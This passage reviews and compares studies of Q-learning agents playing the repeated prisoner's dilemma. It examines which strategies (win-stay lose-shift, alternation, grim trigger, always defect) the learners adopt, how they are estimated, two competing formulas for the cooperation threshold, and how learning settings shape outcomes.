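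The most common cooperative strategy depends on R. At R = 48 it is CDDD by a wide margin. At R = 40 it is WSLS, although tit-for-tat is equally common when δ = 0.95. At R = 32 it is tit-for-tat, which is not an equilibrium when both players use it.

Whether a strategy is an equilibrium is a poor predictor of its share of learners. At R = 48, mutual WSLS is an equilibrium for any δ above 0.087, yet at δ = 0.5 more than 90% of learners defect and none hold WSLS. At R = 40 the threshold is 0.667, but at δ = 0.75 only 0.3% hold WSLS. At R = 32, mutual WSLS is never an equilibrium because T + P (75) exceeds 2R (64), yet 10.3% of learners end up with it at δ = 0.95.

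Kasberger and colleagues mistakenly describe WSLS as an equilibrium in that last treatment. They present it as notable that 92% of learners there always defect when exploration lasts much longer, but this is less surprising because WSLS is not an equilibrium.

### Why so many learners hold CDDD at R = 48

Kasberger and colleagues attribute the survival of CDDD to an outdated value estimate. A learner with a CDDD partner gains T − R by defecting after DD, because defection leads to DC, which is worth as much as the CC that follows cooperation (see the section on alternation). But the pair visits CC every second round and reaches DC only by accident, so the learner's estimate for DC can date from an earlier period of constant joint defection. Such an estimate is too low, which makes the learner undervalue defection after DD relative to cooperation.

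The size of the error this requires depends on the game. The estimate for DC must be too low by more than (T − R) / δ, and an estimate learned entirely during joint defection is too low by δ(R − P) / (1 − δ²). At R = 48 and δ = 0.95, these amounts are 2.1 and 224, so less than 1% of the full error is enough to keep a learner cooperating after DD. At the same δ, the learner needs 7% if R = 40 and 28% if R = 32.

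Even the full error is too small in three of the twelve treatments (R = 32 with δ = 0.5 or 0.75, and R = 40 with δ = 0.5), which are also the only three in which no learner holds CDDD. In the other nine, the CDDD share never rises as the required percentage rises. But the percentage can't be the whole explanation, because R = 48 with δ = 0.75 and R = 40 with δ = 0.95 both require about 7%, yet their CDDD shares are 37.8% and 8.9%.

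### Estimating strategies from moves

With three rounds of memory there are 64 states and therefore 2⁶⁴ strategies, most of which differ only in states that rarely occur, so sorting learners by their Q-tables is no longer practical. For these learners, Kasberger and colleagues use the strategy frequency estimation method, which the economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette published in 2011 for experiments with people. It works backwards from the moves to the strategies most likely to have produced them:

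1. The researchers choose a list of candidate strategies. Kasberger and colleagues use 25, including ALLD, several versions of tit-for-tat and grim trigger, WSLS, and CDDD with its longer-memory relatives.
2. They assume that each learner holds candidate l with probability φₗ. In every round it makes the move that the candidate prescribes with probability σ, and the opposite move otherwise.
3. For each learner i and candidate l, they count the rounds in which the learner's move matches the prescription. With m matches in n rounds, the probability of the observed moves is σᵐ(1 − σ)ⁿ⁻ᵐ.
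4. They choose the values of φ and σ that make the moves of all learners together as probable as possible, by maximising

Σᵢ ln [ Σₗ φₗ σᵐ(1 − σ)ⁿ⁻ᵐ ], where m depends on both i and l.

For example, suppose a learner's moves match WSLS in 49 of 50 rounds and tit-for-tat in 45. If σ is 0.95, each additional match multiplies a candidate's likelihood by 19, so the moves are about 130,000 times as probable under WSLS as under tit-for-tat.

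Like the forced-deviation test, the method needs occasional mistakes to tell cooperative strategies apart. Unlike people, Q-learners that have stopped exploring don't make mistakes on their own. Kasberger and colleagues therefore had each trained pair play 50 more rounds and forced one learner to deviate in three of them, the first typically around round 20. They then estimated the other learner's strategy from its responses.

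They checked the method on learners with one round of memory, whose true strategies they knew from the Q-tables. At R = 48 and δ = 0.9, the estimated share of CDDD was 56.2%, the same as its true share. The estimates for the other strategies were slightly high, at 15.6% for WSLS (true share 15.3%), 11.9% for ALLC (10.6%) and 10.2% for tit-for-tat (8.1%).

Kasberger and colleagues describe the differences as few and minor, which is fair for most treatments. But at R = 32 and δ = 0.9, the method estimated ALLD's share at 79.7%, when the true share was 67.5%. A likely reason is that DDCD, DDCC and DDDC can look exactly like ALLD. A learner that defects after both DD and DC never leaves those two states if it starts in one of them, whatever its partner does, so its responses after CD and CC are never observed.

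The check also provides little evidence about learners with longer memory. Trained learners follow their strategies without error, so an estimated σ below 1 means that some of them use strategies that are not on the list. σ is at least 0.97 in every treatment with one round of memory, but with three rounds it drops to 0.83 at R = 48 and δ = 0.9, where the best-fitting mix of candidate strategies leaves about one move in six unexplained.

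### The plane of R and P under constant exploration

Meylahn and Schäfer cover the payoffs more evenly. With T = 1 and S = 0, they vary R from 0.525 to 0.975 and P from 0.025 to 0.5, both in steps of 0.025. They start one run with every Q-value at the highest payoff, one with every Q-value at the lowest, three from the values of the three equilibria, and five from random values.

The five tracked profiles are mutual ALLD, WSLS, grim trigger, ALLC and CDDD. Together they account for 90% of rounds on average when α = ε = 0.1 and 77% when α = ε = 0.2. The published shares are fractions of the rounds spent in these five profiles.

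ALLD dominates where R is low or P is high. At ε = 0.1, the paper's formula for the boundary between ALLD and cooperative profiles depends only on R − P. It predicts that cooperative profiles dominate when this difference exceeds about 0.70 at δ = 0.55, 0.66 at δ = 0.65, 0.63 at δ = 0.75 and 0.60 at δ = 0.85. The running example has a difference of 0.6 and δ = 0.75, which is just below the threshold, so the formula predicts ALLD. In the simulations, the boundary is curved and departs further from the predicted straight line as δ rises.

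On the cooperative side of the boundary with ALLD, ALLC and CDDD occur mainly where R is close to T. If P is also close to S, ALLC is common and CDDD is rare. By elimination, WSLS must account for most of the tracked cooperation where R is further below T. Meylahn and Schäfer describe these positions for the plane as a whole. A higher δ moves the boundary and so enlarges the cooperative side.

### Comparing the results

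The three studies seem to disagree about what replaces WSLS as conditions improve, but their different payoffs explain much of this. WSLS gives way to ALLC in Schaefer's simulations and to CDDD in those of Kasberger and colleagues. Schaefer's change from WSLS to ALLC comes from a smaller s, which means P moves closer to S. Kasberger and colleagues raise R towards T but keep P at 0.34, well above S. Meylahn and Schäfer also find CDDD in that part of the plane.

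Fading exploration probably also contributes, because it leaves outdated estimates uncorrected. When Kasberger and colleagues kept the exploration rate at 5% or above, fewer learners used CDDD and more used WSLS or ALLC. But CDDD did not disappear, and it also occurs in Meylahn and Schäfer's runs with much more exploration.

The results also agree near the grim trigger threshold. For R = 32, δ + r − 1 is only 0.18 at δ = 0.9 and 0.23 at δ = 0.95. Kasberger and colleagues find the most learners outside the named strategies in these two treatments, about a quarter in each. Schaefer also finds exploitative profiles most often near the threshold.

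The boundary with ALLD is harder to compare. At R = 48, R − P is 0.605, and Meylahn and Schäfer's formula at ε = 0.1 puts the changeover at a δ of about 0.84. This fits Kasberger and colleagues' results, in which the ALLD share falls from 47.2% at δ = 0.75 to 3.3% at δ = 0.9. At R = 40, R − P is only 0.395, and ALLD dominates at every δ under the formula. Yet fewer than a quarter of Kasberger and colleagues' learners settle on ALLD at δ = 0.95. Meylahn and Schäfer did not simulate discount factors above 0.85, so there is no direct test, but cooperation at R = 40 may last only because exploration stops.

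### The disagreement over grim trigger

Schaefer finds a noticeable share of mutual grim trigger in games where defection dominates, even when δ is far above the threshold. Kasberger and colleagues report a share of 0.0% in all twelve treatments for learners with one round of memory, and an estimated share of at most 0.1% for those with longer memory. Mutual grim trigger is also practically absent from Meylahn and Schäfer's runs.

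For Kasberger and colleagues, the classification explains much of the difference. They report that the DDDC learners they count as ALLD are relatively frequent, whereas Schaefer counts mutual DDDC as grim trigger regardless of where play ended.

A grim trigger pair is also very unlikely to end in CC when exploration fades. Both learners would have to cooperate by accident in the same round, and neither could defect by accident afterwards. If a pair holds DDDC throughout the decline of exploration, the chance of this is about β/4, where β is the speed of the decline, or about one in 7,700 in the main runs. The 0.0% therefore measures how rarely grim trigger sustains cooperation in these runs, not how rarely learners acquire the strategy.

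Grim trigger becomes the main cooperative strategy when Kasberger and colleagues put ten learners in a group and assign new partners after each repeated game. Cooperation is rare in these groups, below 10% unless δ = 0.95 and R is at least 40. Each new game gives grim trigger players another chance to cooperate, but this alone doesn't make grim trigger the main cooperative strategy, since two learners who replay the game only with each other still cooperate mainly through CDDD and WSLS. The cause may be the change of partners or the longer training that larger groups need.

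Classification can't explain why grim trigger is absent from Meylahn and Schäfer's runs, because they track mutual DDDC directly. But their learners explore more, which weakens grim trigger. In the running example, grim trigger's value gap after DD, where the pair spends most of its time, falls from 0.092 at ε = 0.01 to 0.042 at ε = 0.1, while ALLD's gap rises slightly, from 0.101 to 0.110. Grim trigger is therefore almost as hard to dislodge as ALLD at ε = 0.01 but much easier at ε = 0.1.

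The shares also depend on the payoffs. Schaefer's range of payoffs includes games close to R = 0.9 and P = 0.8, while Meylahn and Schäfer only consider P up to 0.5. With R = 0.9, P = 0.8 and δ = 0.75, mutual grim trigger is an equilibrium at ε = 0.01 but not at ε = 0.1.

Run length adds to the effect of exploration. Grim trigger differs from ALLD only by cooperating after CC, and at ε = 0.01 a grim trigger pair returns to CC at most about 25 times in one of Schaefer's games. With so few chances to revise it, the learners can keep their preference for cooperating after CC until the end of the game, even though they defect almost all the time. At ε = 0.1, the pair returns to CC hundreds of thousands of times in a run of 200 million rounds.

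The choice between final Q-tables and occupation times is unlikely to be the cause by itself, since the two measures agree on average in long enough runs. But Meylahn and Schäfer find that at low learning and exploration rates, runs from different starts can still have different occupation times after 200 million rounds. Schaefer's final Q-tables at such rates may therefore still depend on where the runs started.

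The most plausible explanation for the larger share in Schaefer's simulations is that his agents explored less and his runs were shorter. His grim trigger shares are averages over all learning and exploration rates. Reporting them separately for α = ε = 0.1, the only setting used in both studies, would test this explanation.

### Conditions that favour each profile

| Profile or strategy | Favourable conditions | Evidence |
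|---|---|---|
| ALLD | Low R, high P, low δ | All three studies |
| WSLS | R well above P but not close to T, high δ | All three studies, though Kasberger and colleagues also find some at R = 32, where it is not an equilibrium |
| ALLC | R close to T, P close to S, high δ | Schaefer; Meylahn and Schäfer |
| CDDD (alternation) | R close to T, P well above S; more common when exploration fades | Kasberger and colleagues; Meylahn and Schäfer |
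| Tit-for-tat | High δ with low or middling R, fading exploration | Kasberger and colleagues |
| Grim trigger | Little exploration in games that favour defection, or changing partners | Schaefer for the first; Kasberger and colleagues for the second |
| Exploitative profiles | δ only slightly above the grim trigger threshold | Schaefer |

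## Two formulas for where cooperation takes over

Two of the three studies also offer a formula separating games where learners mostly defect from games where they mostly cooperate. Schaefer's formula uses the kinetic log-ratio, the index by which he arranged his games. Meylahn and Schäfer's formula is the boundary in R − P from the previous section. Both compare how hard it is to leave defection with how hard it is to leave cooperation, but they measure the difficulty differently and give opposite answers for the running example.

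### A choice between grim trigger and always defect

Schaefer's formula reduces the repeated game to a single choice between always defect (ALLD) and the textbook version of grim trigger, which cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. With T = 1, P = 0, a reward r for joint cooperation and a loss s from cooperating alone, the average discounted payoffs per round are:

| | Other plays grim trigger | Other plays ALLD |
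|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | r | −(1 − δ)s |
| **ALLD** | 1 − δ | 0 |

A grim trigger player who meets a defector loses s in the first round and gets 0 from then on. The first round has weight 1 − δ in the average, so the average loss is (1 − δ)s.

Choosing grim trigger over ALLD therefore gains r − (1 − δ) if the other player also chose grim trigger, and loses (1 − δ)s if the other player chose ALLD. If the other player chooses grim trigger with probability p, the two strategies are equally good at the tipping point

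p* = (1 − δ)s / [r − (1 − δ)(1 − s)].

In a game with δ = 0.75 and r = s = 0.5, the possible gain is 0.25 and the possible loss is 0.125, so p* = 1/3. Grim trigger is the better choice if the other player chooses it with probability above 1/3.

Experimental economists already used this number. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, related laboratory subjects' cooperation to the size of the basin of attraction of always defect (ALLD), which is the range of beliefs, from 0 to p*, that make ALLD the better choice. Schaefer calls the length of this range sizeBAD. When it is below one half, cooperation is "risk dominant", meaning that it is the better choice even against someone who is equally likely to choose either strategy. Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, call it a stark assumption that players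 consider only these two strategies, but they also find that simulated pricing algorithms reproduce the results of the experiments with people.

### From the tipping point to two energies

Schaefer adds a model from evolutionary biology, the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy spreads through a population if it earns more than the average. If p is the share of grim trigger players, it changes at the rate

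p(1 − p) × [p × gain − (1 − p) × loss],

where the gain and the loss are the two amounts above. Below p* the share falls towards 0, and above p* it rises towards 1. Schaefer uses a version with random shocks, which Foster and Young introduced in 1990, because exploration also acts as a kind of random shock.

The potential function turns these dynamics into a landscape:

U(p) = −∫₀ᵖ x(1 − x) [x × gain − (1 − x) × loss] dx.

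The landscape has a peak at p* and a valley on either side, with their bottoms at full defection (p = 0) and full cooperation (p = 1). The cooperative valley has depth U(p*) − U(1), and the defection valley has depth U(p*) − U(0). Schaefer calls these depths kinetic energies because a ball rolling down from the peak would gain that much kinetic energy. In the example they are 0.01235 and 0.00193, so the cooperative valley is 6.4 times as deep.

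Solving the integral gives a general expression for this ratio:

energy ratio = (1 − p*)³(1 + p*) / [p*³(2 − p*)].

The kinetic log-ratio then subtracts a term for the discount factor:

kinetic log-ratio = ln(energy ratio) − ln[δ / (1 − δ)].

In the example this is ln 6.4 − ln 3 = 0.76.

Schaefer argues that the log-ratio contains more information than sizeBAD because it takes the energies into account. But the energy ratio depends only on p*, so the two measures rank games in the same order for any fixed discount factor, and only the discount term adds information. He also objects that sizeBAD doesn't change when r increases if s = 0. The log-ratio doesn't change either, because p* is 0 in that case, so the defection valley has no depth and the log-ratio is infinite.

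### The fitted frontier

According to Schaefer, cooperative profiles start to spread when the kinetic log-ratio reaches

ln[K(α) × ε],

where K(α) is a number he estimated from his simulations for each learning rate. He used only games with δ + r − 1 above about one half, where the change from defection to cooperation is abrupt. For each combination of δ and r, he located the log-ratio at which the share of cooperative profiles rose most steeply. He then chose the K(α) that brought the formula closest to these points.

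The estimates are about 31 at α = 0.01 and 1,430 at α = 0.1, which puts the frontier at −1.16 for α = ε = 0.01 and at 4.96 for α = ε = 0.1. The game with a log-ratio of 0.76 is therefore on the cooperative side at the lower setting and on the defecting side at the higher one. Because its δ + r − 1 is only 0.25, the actual change between the two settings is probably more gradual than the two frontiers imply.

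The frontier is easier to interpret as a limit on the tipping point. Cooperation should spread if p* is below these values:

| δ | α = ε = 0.01 | α = ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.06 |

At δ = 0.75, the first setting requires the possible gain from grim trigger to be about as large as the possible loss, and the second requires it to be about nine times as large. The limit also gets stricter as δ rises, but p* usually falls faster than the limit, so the stricter limit doesn't make patience harmful.

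The first column shows why the log-ratio can improve on the simple rule that p* should be below one half. The two nearly coincide at δ = 0.75 but differ at higher and lower discount factors. Schaefer compared them at α = ε = 0.01 on two grids of δ and s, one for r = 0.775 and one for r = 0.975, and the log-ratio matched the simulated frontier more closely.

The fit is still rough. The mean squared error is between 1.3 and 1.8 depending on the learning rate, so the typical error is 1.1 to 1.3 units of the log-ratio, or a factor of three to four in the energy ratio. Part of the error comes from the sampling, since the simulated log-ratios are about one unit apart for each δ and r.

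Schaefer says he has no theoretical derivation. He tried the replicator dynamics because of an earlier result that Q-learners without memory approximately follow such dynamics if their probability of choosing an action rises gradually with its rating. His own learners have memory and use ε-greedy choice. Using grim trigger payoffs brings in some dependence on past moves, but his definition of cooperation excludes mutual grim trigger. The formula thus predicts the spread of win-stay lose-shift (WSLS) and always cooperate (ALLC) from the payoffs of a different strategy. Its success is evidence that p* and δ capture much of what matters, but not that learners in effect choose between grim trigger and always defect (ALLD).

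### Comparing the value gaps of two equilibria

Meylahn and Schäfer start from the Q-values instead. In the general theory of random disturbances, the stability of an equilibrium depends on the size of the fluctuations and the height of the barrier they must overcome. For a pair of Q-learners, the barrier is the value gap, since a learner changes its strategy when the order of two Q-values reverses. Meylahn and Schäfer compare the smallest gap under mutual WSLS with the smallest gap under mutual ALLD, and predict that cooperation dominates if the WSLS gap is larger.

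The derivation has three steps.

1. **The gap under ALLD.** The other player defects with probability 1 − ε/2 and cooperates by accident otherwise. Defecting is better by P − S in the first case and by T − R in the second. Neither action affects what the other player intends to do next, so the gap is the same in all four states:

   (1 − ε/2)(P − S) + (ε/2)(T − R).

2. **The gap under WSLS.** The gap is smallest after joint cooperation (CC) and joint defection (DD), where the other player intends to cooperate. Cooperating then costs (1 − ε/2)(T − R) + (ε/2)(P − S) now. In return, it raises the probability that the two moves match by 1 − ε, and a match raises the next round's expected payoff by (1 − ε/2)(R − P) − (ε/2)(T − S). The gap is the discounted benefit minus the cost:

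   δ(1 − ε)[(1 − ε/2)(R − P) − (ε/2)(T − S)] − (1 − ε/2)(T − R) − (ε/2)(P − S).

3. **The critical discount factor.** When the two gaps are equal, the cost from step 2 and the gap from step 1 add up to (T − R) + (P − S), and ε drops out of that sum. The critical value is therefore

   δ_c = (T + P − R − S) / {(1 − ε)[(1 − ε/2)(R − P) − (ε/2)(T − S)]}.

Meylahn and Schäfer's learning rule multiplies payoffs by 1 − δ, so the gaps expressed in their units should also contain this factor, but the formulas in their appendix omit it. The omission doesn't affect the boundary, because the factor is the same on both sides and cancels.

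Without exploration, the condition becomes

δ > (T − R) / (R − P) + (P − S) / (R − P).

The first term is the threshold that Usui and Ueda derived for mutual WSLS to be an equilibrium. The second is the additional patience needed to make WSLS as hard to leave as ALLD. The sucker's payoff S appears only in the second term. A lower S makes ALLD more stable, because a player who cooperates with a defector gets less, but it does not change whether WSLS is an equilibrium when nobody explores.

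In the running example the numbers are:

| | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ALLD gap | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| Smallest WSLS gap at δ = 0.75 | 0.150 | 0.061 |
| WSLS is an equilibrium for | δ > 0.5 | δ > 0.620 |
| WSLS is more stable than ALLD for | δ > 0.667 | δ > 0.855 |

At δ = 0.75 and ε = 0.1, WSLS is an equilibrium, but its gap is only slightly more than half the ALLD gap.

In some games, no discount factor is high enough for cooperation to take over. With T = 1, S = 0 and ε = 0.1, the critical discount factor is above 1 whenever R − P is below about 0.56.

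### How well the boundary fits

Meylahn and Schäfer test the formula by using it to predict whether cooperative profiles take up more than half of the rounds spent in the five tracked profiles. They score these predictions with the macro F1 score, which is the average of the F1 scores for cooperation and defection. The F1 score of an outcome is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of predictions of that outcome that are correct, and recall is the share of actual cases of that outcome that the formula predicts.

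At α = ε = 0.1, there are 1,520 combinations of R, P and δ. The published scores imply roughly these counts:

| | Formula predicts cooperation | Formula predicts defection |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation dominates in the simulations** | 326 | 79 |
| **Defection dominates in the simulations** | 14 | 1,101 |

For cooperation, precision is 0.96 and recall is 0.81, which gives an F1 score of about 0.88. The F1 score for defection is about 0.96, so the macro average is 0.92. A rule that always predicted defection would be right in 73% of these games, but its macro F1 score would be only 0.42 because its F1 score for cooperation would be zero.

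Across the nine combinations of learning and exploration rates, the macro F1 score ranges from 0.908 to 0.924. The score falls as the discount factor δ rises, which Meylahn and Schäfer attribute to slow convergence, since at high δ even 200 million rounds may not be enough for the occupation times to settle. The scores at lower learning and exploration rates fit this explanation. The score is 0.849 at α = ε = 0.05 and 0.819 at α = ε = 0.025, and both sets of runs are too short by Meylahn and Schäfer's own test.

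They also shifted the boundary in the direction of R, P or δ and recalculated the score over all settings together. The score fell in every direction, so the good fit isn't just a result of most games being far from the boundary. Unlike Schaefer's frontier, the formula has no fitted parameters.

At α = ε = 0.1, however, the formula predicts cooperation too rarely. It wrongly predicts defection in about 79 games and wrongly predicts cooperation in only about 14.

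### The premises behind the boundary

Meylahn and Schäfer call their boundary heuristic, and each of its premises is a simplification.

They justify assuming equal fluctuations by pointing out that the exploration rate is the same in both equilibria, but they acknowledge that fluctuations in the Q-values also depend on the payoffs. In the running example with α = ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.75, the difference is large. Under WSLS, a single accidental defection by the other player is enough to reverse the learner's preference after CC (see the section on WSLS). Under ALLD, accidental cooperation by the other player usually strengthens the learner's existing preference, because the learner gets T instead of P, which raises its estimate for defecting.

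One unlucky round can reverse a WSLS learner's preference, but an ALLD learner's reverses only after a long period without accidental moves. The ALLD learner's equilibrium values are 0.58 for defecting and 0.47 for cooperating, and the 0.58 includes occasional payoffs of T when the other player cooperates by accident. Without those payoffs, the estimate for defecting after DD sinks towards 0.4 and falls below 0.47 after about 40 rounds. The chance that the other player makes no accidental move for that long is roughly one in eight.

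This asymmetry should make the formula overpredict WSLS, but most of its errors at this setting are underpredictions. Some other factor missing from the formula must favour cooperation.

**Escape through the weakest state.** The formula depends only on the smallest gap, not on which strategy a reversal leads to. Under WSLS, the gap is the same after CC and after DD. A learner that reverses its preference after CC switches to CDDD, which still cooperates after joint defection, while one that reverses it after DD switches to grim trigger, which keeps defecting. The second change is more likely to end in lasting defection, but the formula treats the two alike.

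The comparison assumes that the pair spends its time in mutual WSLS or mutual ALLD, but Meylahn and Schäfer say that their learners also spend time in mutual ALLC and mutual CDDD. The test counts both as cooperative, but the formula omits them, which is a plausible reason why it underestimates cooperation. Omitting grim trigger matters less because it rarely occurs in the simulations.

The learning rate α is missing from the formula because it affects the size of the fluctuations, which the first premise treats as equal, not the size of the gaps. In Schaefer's formula, by contrast, raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 at a fixed ε moves the frontier by 3.8 units.

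### Opposite answers for the running example

In Schaefer's form, the running example has r = 0.667 and s = 0.111. At α = ε = 0.1, the two formulas give these predictions:

| δ | Kinetic log-ratio (frontier: 4.96) | Schaefer's prediction | Critical δ | Meylahn and Schäfer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6.4 | Cooperation | 0.855 | Defection |
| 0.84 | 7.7 | Cooperation | 0.855 | Defection |

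By the first formula, cooperation takes over at a δ of about 0.64, and by the second at 0.855.

The two studies' different measures probably do not explain this. Schaefer's frontier marks the steepest rise in the share of cooperative final Q-tables, which can come before the share reaches one half. Meylahn and Schäfer's boundary is meant to mark where cooperative profiles take up half of the tracked rounds. But at δ = 0.84, δ + r − 1 is just above one half, and cooperation rises abruptly in such games, so the two points should be close together.

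Schaefer's main games are also much shorter and start from optimistic Q-values, which could contribute to the difference. The frontier stayed accurate both with pessimistic starting values and in his five-million-round games, so the shorter runs probably don't explain most of the difference, though even those games are only a fortieth as long as Meylahn and Schäfer's runs.

Errors in the formulas are a simpler explanation. At δ = 0.75, the example lies outside the range that Schaefer used to estimate K(α), and its log-ratio is 1.5 above the frontier, not much more than the typical error of 1.2. At δ = 0.84, the first formula is more reliable, while the second is close to its tipping point. The WSLS gap is 0.103 and the ALLD gap is 0.110, and raising R from 0.7 to 0.704 would reverse the prediction. Since the second formula misses about a fifth of the cooperative games at this setting and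 does worse at high δ, cooperation is the better guess at δ = 0.84, but the outcome at δ = 0.75 is less certain.

The disagreement is not limited to one game, because the formulas weigh the payoffs differently. With T = 1, S = 0, δ = 0.75 and α = ε = 0.1, both boundaries are straight lines in the plane of R and P. Cooperation requires R > 0.25 + 3.0P in the first formula and R > 0.63 + P in the second:

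| P | Lowest R for cooperation, Schaefer | Lowest R for cooperation, Meylahn and Schäfer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | None | 0.93 |

The lines cross near P = 0.19, and the first formula is more favourable to cooperation below that value and less favourable above it. At this discount factor, Schaefer's estimation range includes points on his line only for P above about 0.18, close to the crossing. The large difference at P = 0.1 therefore depends on applying his formula to games he left out of the estimation.

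The first formula probably overpredicts cooperation when P is low because it uses grim trigger payoffs. A grim trigger player loses s to a constant defector only once, whereas a WSLS player loses it every second round, and the defector gains each time. If WSLS replaced grim trigger in the payoff table, the tipping point in the running example at δ = 0.75 would rise from 0.0625 to 0.4, and the log-ratio would fall from 6.4 to about 0. The frontier of 4.96 would no longer apply, since K(α) would need a new estimate, but the size of the change shows how much the prediction depends on a strategy that the learners seldom use to cooperate.

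Meylahn and Schäfer do not compare their boundary with the kinetic log-ratio, but their data would allow the comparison. Their 1,520 games at α = ε = 0.1 include the running example at δ = 0.75 and many others on which the formulas disagree. Scoring both formulas on the same occupation times would hold the measure, run length and starting values fixed, so that only the formulas differ.

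## How the learners' own settings change the outcome

Pairs of learners with the same payoffs and discount factor can still settle into different strategy profiles. Changing the starting values, the learning rate, the amount of exploration, the length of the run or the number of past rounds the learners remember can each change which profile a pair ends up in.

### Starting values

Schaefer ran his games from two kinds of start. The optimistic one, used in his main results, sets every Q-value to the value of permanent joint cooperation. The pessimistic one sets every Q-value to the value of permanent joint defection. In the running example these are 2.8 and 0.4. The table shows the target that each outcome then produces in a learner's first update:

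| Outcome of the round | Payoff | Target if all entries are 2.8 | Target if all entries are 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.7 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Both defect | 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Learner defects on a cooperator | 1 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Learner cooperates with a defector | 0 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

Joint defection turns out worse than an optimistic learner estimates. With α = 0.1, one round of joint defection after DD lowers its estimate for defecting in that state from 2.8 to 2.74, so it now prefers to cooperate there. For a pessimistic learner, joint defection turns out exactly as estimated. If it then tries cooperating once after DD and the other player defects, its estimate for cooperating there falls to 0.39, and it prefers defection until a later chance event changes its estimates.

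Schaefer found fewer cooperative profiles with the pessimistic start across the range of games he studied. Their share also rose less steeply at his frontier, but the frontier stayed in the same place.

Initial Q-values fade quickly in states that the pair visits constantly, but the strategy profile they lead to can last much longer. Even at Schaefer's lowest learning rate of 0.01, a learner that stays in joint cooperation with δ = 0.75 loses half of any initial error in about 280 rounds.

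### Runs that are too short to forget the start

Suppose a pair only ever holds mutual win-stay lose-shift (WSLS) or mutual always defect (ALLD), leaves each at random, and stays equally long in both on average. In the long run, it spends half its time in each. The next table shows how far a finite run can be from that:

| Average stay in a profile | Chance of WSLS after 1 million rounds, starting in WSLS | The same, starting in ALLD | Typical range of WSLS occupation times in ten runs of 200 million rounds |
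|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 rounds | 50% | 50% | 0.05 |
| 2 million rounds | 68% | 32% | 0.15 |
| 20 million rounds | 95% | 5% | 0.5 |

When a pair of learners stays in one strategy profile for 20 million rounds, the result of a million-round game depends mostly on where the pair started. Because of this slow mixing, the pair would eventually divide its time among the profiles in the same way from any start, but it changes profile too rarely for a million rounds to show this.

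Meylahn and Schäfer test for this problem by running ten games from different starts for 200 million rounds each. A setting passes if, for each of the five profiles they track, the highest and lowest occupation times among the ten runs differ by less than 0.05. In the two-profile example, a pair would typically pass only if its average stay were shorter than about 210,000 rounds, which would mean almost a thousand stays per run.

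The test covered 2,000 combinations of settings, with the learning rate α and exploration rate ε between 0.01 and 0.2 and the discount factor δ between 0.65 and 0.85. Combinations with low learning and exploration rates fail. The border between passing and failing is sharp at most discount factors, and the lowest exploration rate that passes is roughly proportional to δ/α, so halving the learning rate requires about twice as much exploration. At δ = 0.85 the border is blurred because many pairs of agents keep switching between profiles after long stays. Their occupation times may be misleading even when they look close to agreement.

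The ten runs differ in their random draws as well as their starts, so a failure shows that the run is too short for a reliable estimate, but not that the start is responsible. A pass may not hold for other payoffs, since the test used only one pair of payoffs for each setting, taken from the middle of the region where ALLD, WSLS and grim trigger are all equilibria. Preliminary simulations suggested that the payoffs matter little for convergence. But runs should differ most in games where the two agents divide their time evenly between defection and cooperation, and the test may not have included such games.

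The test raises doubts about the shares Schaefer reports at low learning and exploration rates. In 99 of his 100 combinations of α and ε, the product αε is smaller than at α = ε = 0.1. Meylahn and Schäfer treat that setting as a borderline case at high discount factors, even with runs 200 times as long as his. Pessimistic starts also led to less cooperation, which is consistent with slow mixing.

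Schaefer's five-million-round games don't resolve this. He repeated only the games with an optimistic start, at rates of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and got similar results. In the example with stays of 20 million rounds, the chance of WSLS after an optimistic start would fall only from 95% to 80% between one and five million rounds, still far from 50%. Games of the same length with a pessimistic start would be a better test, because the results from the two starts should converge if the games are long enough.

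### Learning rate

A lower learning rate reduces the effect of each accidental move. In the running example at ε = 0.1, a single accidental defection can reverse a WSLS learner's preference after joint cooperation only if α is above about 0.059. However, a pair with a low learning rate also takes longer to leave defection.

Zheng and colleagues reproduce a map, from a 2023 study by Ding and colleagues, of how much two Q-learners cooperate at different values of α and δ. The payoffs are T = 1.2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2, with ε = 0.01. The map has three regions:

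| Learning rate | Discount factor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | High cooperation, sustained by WSLS |
| Low | Low | Some cooperation |
| High | Any, or low α with an unfavourable δ | Defection |

The last row is only a rough description, because defection fills all of the map outside the other two regions. The two players' payoffs are almost equal except near the borders of the high-cooperation region, where they differ visibly.

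Without exploration, mutual WSLS is an equilibrium in this game for any δ above 0.2, and mutual grim trigger is one for any δ above 0.167. Cooperation can't be an equilibrium below 0.167, so any cooperation that appears there must come from errors in the learners' estimates.

Schaefer's simulations also favour cooperation at low learning rates, as his K(α) reflects. In Meylahn and Schäfer's simulations, if either the learning rate α or the exploration rate ε rises from 0.1 to 0.2 while the other stays at 0.1, the combined share of the five tracked profiles falls from 90% to between 81% and 83%, and the learners spend more time in the other 251 profiles.

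### Noise that helps learners leave defection

Noise can break up win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), but many pairs of learners would never reach it without noise. Barfuss and Meylahn compared noisy learners with the noise-free limit of the same learning process and found that noise doubled the final rate of cooperation, to as much as 80%.

A simplified calculation shows why the noise-free limit is so unfavourable. Suppose both players learn exact best replies, as in Usui and Ueda's model, but switch at the same time instead of taking turns. For the running example without exploration, the 256 starting profiles lead to these outcomes:

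| Outcome | Starting profiles |
|---|---|
| Mutual ALLD | 169 |
| Mutual WSLS | 4 |
| Mutual grim trigger | 1 |
| The players hold two different equilibrium strategies and swap them forever | 82 |

Real learners move gradually, so these counts don't predict their behaviour. In a 2025 article in the journal *Chaos*, Meylahn analysed the corresponding basins of attraction for batched Q-learning, which are the sets of starting points that lead to each equilibrium. In the noise-free limit, a pair that starts in the basin of ALLD stays there.

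Researchers can control the noise by changing B, the number of rounds that a batch learner plays between updates. Geng and colleagues derive the variance of one update to an entry for large batches:

variance ≈ α²v / (Bπ)

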